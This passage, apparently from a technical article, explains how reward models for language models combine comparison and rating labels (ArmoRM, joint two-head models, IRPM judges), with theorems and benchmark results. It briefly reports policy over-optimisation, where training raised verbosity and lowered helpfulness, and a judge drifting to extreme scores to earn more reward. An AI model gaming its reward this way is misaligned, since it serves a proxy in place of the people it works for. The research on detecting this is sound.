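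Freezing the features also reduced the compute needed for training. The team fitted the regression on an ordinary processor and trained the gate on a single graphics card. Because the regression is least squares on frozen features, a developer could add new ratings with the exact update described earlier, though the gate might then need retraining. However, the weights change from prompt to prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't control how this moves the overall level of the scores. Responses to two different prompts can therefore get the same final score but differ in quality, even though the parts of the score are predicted ratings.

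ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, while the comparison model whose network it was built on scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), while accuracy on easy chat pairs fell slightly. ArmoRM was also trained on hundreds of thousands of ratings and about a million comparisons, so the extra data may explain part of the gain.

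### Training both heads together

ArmoRM's ratings can't change its frozen features. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead fine-tune one network with two linear heads, so that each kind of label shapes the features used by the other. With features $f_\theta$, their loss is the average over comparisons of

$$-\log\sigma\big(w_S\cdot[f_\theta(x,y^+)-f_\theta(x,y^-)]\big)$$

plus the average over rated responses of

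$$\big\|W_M^\top f_\theta(x,y)-s\big\|^2,$$

where $s$ lists a response's ratings on several attributes. The head $w_S$ gives a comparison score, and $W_M$ predicts the ratings. The two sets of labels can cover different prompts and responses. A developer can use either head afterwards or average them, and each response takes only one pass through the network.

The theoretical link between the losses starts from the slope of the logistic function, which never exceeds 1/4. An error in a score gap therefore causes an error at most a quarter as large in the predicted preference. If the scores have mean squared error $\mathrm{MSE}$ and the errors of the two responses are uncorrelated, the average error in the predicted preference is at most

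$$\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

With a typical score error of 0.5, that is about 18 percentage points. If the two errors tend to have opposite signs, the 2 under the root can rise to 4. Accurate scores guarantee accurate preferences, but a prompt offset can make the scores badly wrong without affecting the preferences.

By the paper's first theorem, once both heads have converged, the average predicted rating $r_m$ is at least $c\,r_s-\varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is the comparison score. The theorem assumes that ratings and preferences are positively correlated, which makes $c$ positive. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use it to explain why a policy trained on the comparison head alone does as well as one trained on both. The guarantee is weak when $\varepsilon$ is large. With $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, comparison scores of 4 and 2 guarantee only that the ratings are at least 1 and 0, so the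 second response could still have the higher rating. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with squared error. It works for two heads fitted separately on any fixed features, so it doesn't show that training them together helps.

A second theorem describes that benefit in terms of Fisher information. Both kinds of label add information about the shared weights $\theta$, so the estimates of both heads become less variable. This holds if one set of features can fit both kinds of label. If annotators favor different things when they rate and when they compare, the shared features may fit each kind of label less well than separate features would, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

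### What the joint model gained

Both heads scored higher than models trained on one kind of label. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 ratings, the comparison head scored 77.8 on RewardBench, against 68.5 for a model trained on the comparisons alone. The rating head scored 79.9, against 66.0 for ratings alone. The joint model had more labels than either of the other models, which could explain much of the improvement. In a smaller test, the team made the comparisons from the same ratings, so the joint model had no extra labels. The rating head still gained about 6 points, but the models trained on ratings alone scored close to chance, so they may have been badly trained.

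The team also tested a 2-billion-parameter model on data unlike its training comparisons. The table shows accuracy on pairs both from Unified-Feedback, the training source, and from two other benchmarks.

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| The same plus ratings | 72.9% | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 comparisons | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
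| The same plus ratings | 76.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |

A reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 ratings did at least as well on all three tests as one trained on ten times as many comparisons. The gain was largest on HHH-Alignment, which tests whether responses are helpful, honest and harmless.

To test policy training outside the reward models' training distribution, the researchers trained the reward models on the Skywork team's 80,000 comparisons and took the policy's prompts from Unified-Feedback. They also trained the joint model on HelpSteer2 responses, but kept only those that already appeared in the comparisons, so it had extra labels but no extra text. With the joint model, the policy's gold score rose steadily under both PPO and best-of-n sampling.

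Averaging a ratings model and a comparison model, trained separately, also gave a steady rise in gold score with PPO. But with best-of-n sampling, the average did worse than the comparison model alone because the ratings model was weak, so ratings don't automatically protect a policy. With the larger Mistral model, the ordinary comparison model showed no clear over-optimisation on the new prompts, though the joint model still led to higher gold scores.

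GPT-4o also compared the trained policies on 500 prompts. It chose the joint model's policy over the comparison model's in 76% of cases when the reward models were trained on 40,000 comparisons, and in 71% when they were trained on 400,000.

To explain the difference, the team scored each policy's responses on five attributes. Training against the comparison model raised only complexity and verbosity and lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while training against the joint model raised all five. But the scores came from the joint model's rating head, which gave the second policy an advantage because that head shares its features with the reward used to train it. The study supports using both kinds of label, but it didn't train a policy against ratings alone, so it can't show that ratings delay over-optimisation better than comparisons do.

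### Judges that score one response but learn from pairs

Some reward models are language models that write a short critique before giving a score. Judging responses one at a time avoids the cost of comparing every pair, but training a judge to do so usually takes ratings. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, train such a judge on comparisons:

1. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques with scores for the preferred response and, separately, four for the rejected one.
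2. A judgement of the preferred response earns 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. A judgement of the rejected response earns 1 if its score is below the preferred response's average. If annotators called the preferred response "much better", the scores must differ by more than one point.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the judgements that earned more than others of the same response more likely.

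Suppose the judge gives the preferred response 8, 7, 5 and 8, for an average of 7, and the rejected one 6, 7, 4 and 5, for an average of 5.5. Only the 5 for the preferred response and the 7 for the rejected one receive −1, so the critiques that came with those two scores become less likely.

Training collapsed when the team instead rewarded each judgement with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(s^+-s^-)$, averaged over the scores of the other response. This probability keeps rising as the gap widens, so the judge could earn more reward by pushing the scores apart even when their order was already right. With the simpler rule, all four judgements of a response earn the same reward once the order is clear, so training on that pair stops. *Think Before You Score* reports the same drift to extreme scores in a judge of images and fixes it with a reward that stops growing once the gap exceeds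 a set margin. That judge first learned a scale from about 48,000 scored examples, then trained on some 4,000 pairs to refine the order.

IRPM has no ratings to set its scale. Its scores initially depend on how the language model already uses numbers such as 7, and the pairs don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt.

Song, Xie and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 21,000 pairs. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and resist the influence of style, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

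| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical score, squared error | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| Numerical score, Bradley-Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Judge that reads both responses | 84.3 | 71.1 |
| IRPM, which reads one response | 79.6 | 74.6 |

Both judges beat both numerical models. The squared-error result is weak evidence about ratings, because the dataset records which response people preferred and how strongly, not how good each one was.

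A judge that scores one response at a time can also give two responses the same score, which happened in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging eight judgements per response cut this to 0.5% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but took eight times as much computation. The computation still grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

IRPM, a judge built by Song, Xie and colleagues, needed eight judgements per prompt in policy training with eight responses per prompt, while a rival that compared each response with four others needed 32. IRPM also took 210 seconds per training step to judge responses, compared with 560 for another judge that reads pairs. It took 22 hours longer to train than that judge but saved 61 hours of policy training. A plain Bradley-Terry model was even faster.

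Training against IRPM raised the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The score rose to 56.6% when IRPM averaged four judgements. Both scores were higher than the policy's score after training against an older Skywork comparison model with 27 billion parameters. The two reward models had different base models and training data, and only IRPM wrote out its reasoning, so the results don't show which of these differences mattered.
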